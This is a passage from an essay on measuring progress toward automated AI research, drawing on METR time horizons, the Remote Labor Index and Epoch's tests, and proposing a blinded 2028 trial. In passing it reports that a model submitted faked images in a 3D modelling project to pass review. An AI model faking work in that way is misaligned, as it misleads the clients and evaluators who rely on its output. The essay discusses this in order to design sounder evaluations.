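METR's best-known measure offers an outside check on the intern. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a collection of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of the form

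P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A model's horizon is longer than the tasks it can do reliably. For example, a model with a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative b of 0.86 would succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 200-hour tasks. An employer who needed an 80 percent success rate could trust it with tasks that take a working day, but not with tasks that take a week.

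In 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra three days before declaring success, so this is good independent evidence that the company had a system able to do some well-defined tasks lasting several days. On a generous reading of its definition, OpenAI very probably met its goal.

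A stricter reading would require the intern to succeed at most such tasks in OpenAI's own offices, and the November figures make that doubtful, at least for unaided work. Fitting METR's formula to the two October success rates, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a horizon of a little over two hours. Extending the curve to three-day tasks gives a success rate of about 18 percent. Two data points can't support a precise estimate, but the gap between two hours and a working week is too large for that imprecision to explain.

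The gap may be partly because METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a large body of company code and on preferences that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's researchers may also have stepped in when an agent would eventually have succeeded alone. Whatever the cause, "tasks that would take a few days" is a vague goal unless it specifies which tasks and under what conditions the agent does them.

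The same caution applies to forecasts for 2028. From November 2026 to March 2028 is 16 months, or about 4.4 doublings at METR's latest rate, which would take the horizon from one working week to about 22 if the trend continues. Even that might not be enough for a research project, because the trend comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. METR's update also included work that depends on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, which is a large part of what an AI researcher does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

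### Would a client pay for it?

The Remote Labor Index uses work that somebody has already paid for, much as Nilsson's employment test used ordinary jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

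The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 of the 240 projects, so its final rate could have been anywhere from 14.6 to about 24 percent, depending on the remaining 22. Fable 5 also had the advantage of a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other two. These results predate the autumn's models, which may do better.

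The index gives reason to doubt that human working time is a good general measure of how hard a task is for AI. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but Xinzhiyuan reports that this pattern did not hold across the index's wider range of fields. An agent might easily finish a routine data project that would take a freelancer days, yet get a drawing wrong that would take the freelancer an hour.

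It also gives a strong reason to use human judges. When the organisers tried AI reviewers, they rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. OpenAI used an AI program to judge whether its agents succeeded, though checking whether code works may be easier than judging an architect's drawing.

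Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the best models earned an average of 65 percent of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models Epoch tested, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can earn two-thirds of the marks and still hand in work that a manager would send back, so the same ability can count as a near success or a failure depending on the threshold.

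| | Research intern | METR's time horizon | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Well-defined research requests from OpenAI's staff | A collection of tasks that METR has timed or estimated | 240 freelance projects |
| Threshold | No pass rate set when the goal was announced | None, since the result is a length of time | A reasonable client would accept the work, but no target share |
| Conditions | Human direction, with no limit on how much | The model works alone | The agent works alone, within 24 hours and a budget |
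| Date | September 2026 | None | None |
| Judge | OpenAI | METR, largely with automatic checks | Human reviewers |

Adding a threshold and a date turns METR's horizon or the Remote Labor Index into a target, such as "a system will score at least 50 percent on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, at a cost of no more than $150 per project."

### Rewriting the goal for 2028

The definition of the automated researcher needs more work than that, because people already describe it in different ways. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects." In September 2026 OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision" to advance AI. Kahn expects it to set its own research questions. A system could satisfy one of these descriptions and not the others, and in April 2028 OpenAI could choose among them.

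Here is a version that a believer and a doubter could both sign in advance:

- By 31 March 2028, OpenAI hands over one finished system, which nobody may change afterwards.
- Outside research groups then supply 50 unanswered questions about AI, each of which they expect to take a skilled researcher about four weeks. The believer and the doubter each approve half of them.
- For each question, the system and an experienced human researcher work separately for up to four weeks, with the same computing power for experiments. The system gets no human help and a single attempt, and may cost no more than $50,000 to run. The human uses no AI agents.
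- An editor puts both reports into the same format. Three specialists with no ties to an AI company, whom the believer and the doubter choose together, compare them without knowing which is which.
- The system scores a point if its main result can be reproduced and at least two specialists find its report as good as the human's or better. OpenAI has met the goal if the system scores 25 points or more, and the organisers publish every report either way.

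One question might be why a small language model loses an old skill when it learns a new one, and whether a certain change in training prevents this. The brief would state the question but not the experiments, so the system would have to decide what to try, notice when an approach was failing, and judge when the evidence was good enough. OpenAI's researchers and METR's staff found these abilities to be the weakest.

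The threshold of 25 out of 50 tests whether the system is about as good as the people it competes with. Human projects often fail too, so a fixed quality mark might be unfair to the system if the questions turned out to be very hard. Luck would play a small part. A system with a true chance of 40 percent of matching the human on each question would have about a 10 percent chance of passing, rising to about 94 percent if its true chance were 60 percent.

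Some of the rules guard against Goodhart's law. OpenAI couldn't train the system on the questions, because nobody would choose them until after the handover, and it couldn't run ten versions and submit the best. Requiring results to be reproducible would catch work like GPT-5.5's faked images. The spending limit is roughly what a median OpenAI researcher's agents cost over 20 working days in October 2026, at $2,400 a day in list prices. OpenAI could easily afford the whole trial, which would cost at most $2.5 million for the system, plus experiments, specialists and 50 months of researchers' pay.

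The rule most open to dispute is the ban on the human competitor using AI agents. Hardly any AI researcher will work without agents by 2028, so a doubter might call the comparison artificial. But if the human used them too, the trial would instead measure what a person adds to an AI system. The two sides could choose either version, as long as they did so before seeing any results.

Anthropic fixed a threshold in advance and let outsiders examine the evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's July 2026 safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing that research, not from more computing power or other inputs. METR then investigated with deep access to the company.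 The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

An estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and the interval extends well to either side. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" it. The policy would have been easier to apply if it had specified whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval had to reach 2. Outsiders also can't fully check the judgement, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The rewritten goal avoids both problems, because a pass requires at least 25 points and anyone can read the reports.

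The goal leaves out Kahn's requirement that the system set its own research questions. The specialists could compare the system's proposals with a human's, but they would be guessing which questions were worth asking. Finding out can take years, which is too long for a goal that somebody has to judge in 2028.
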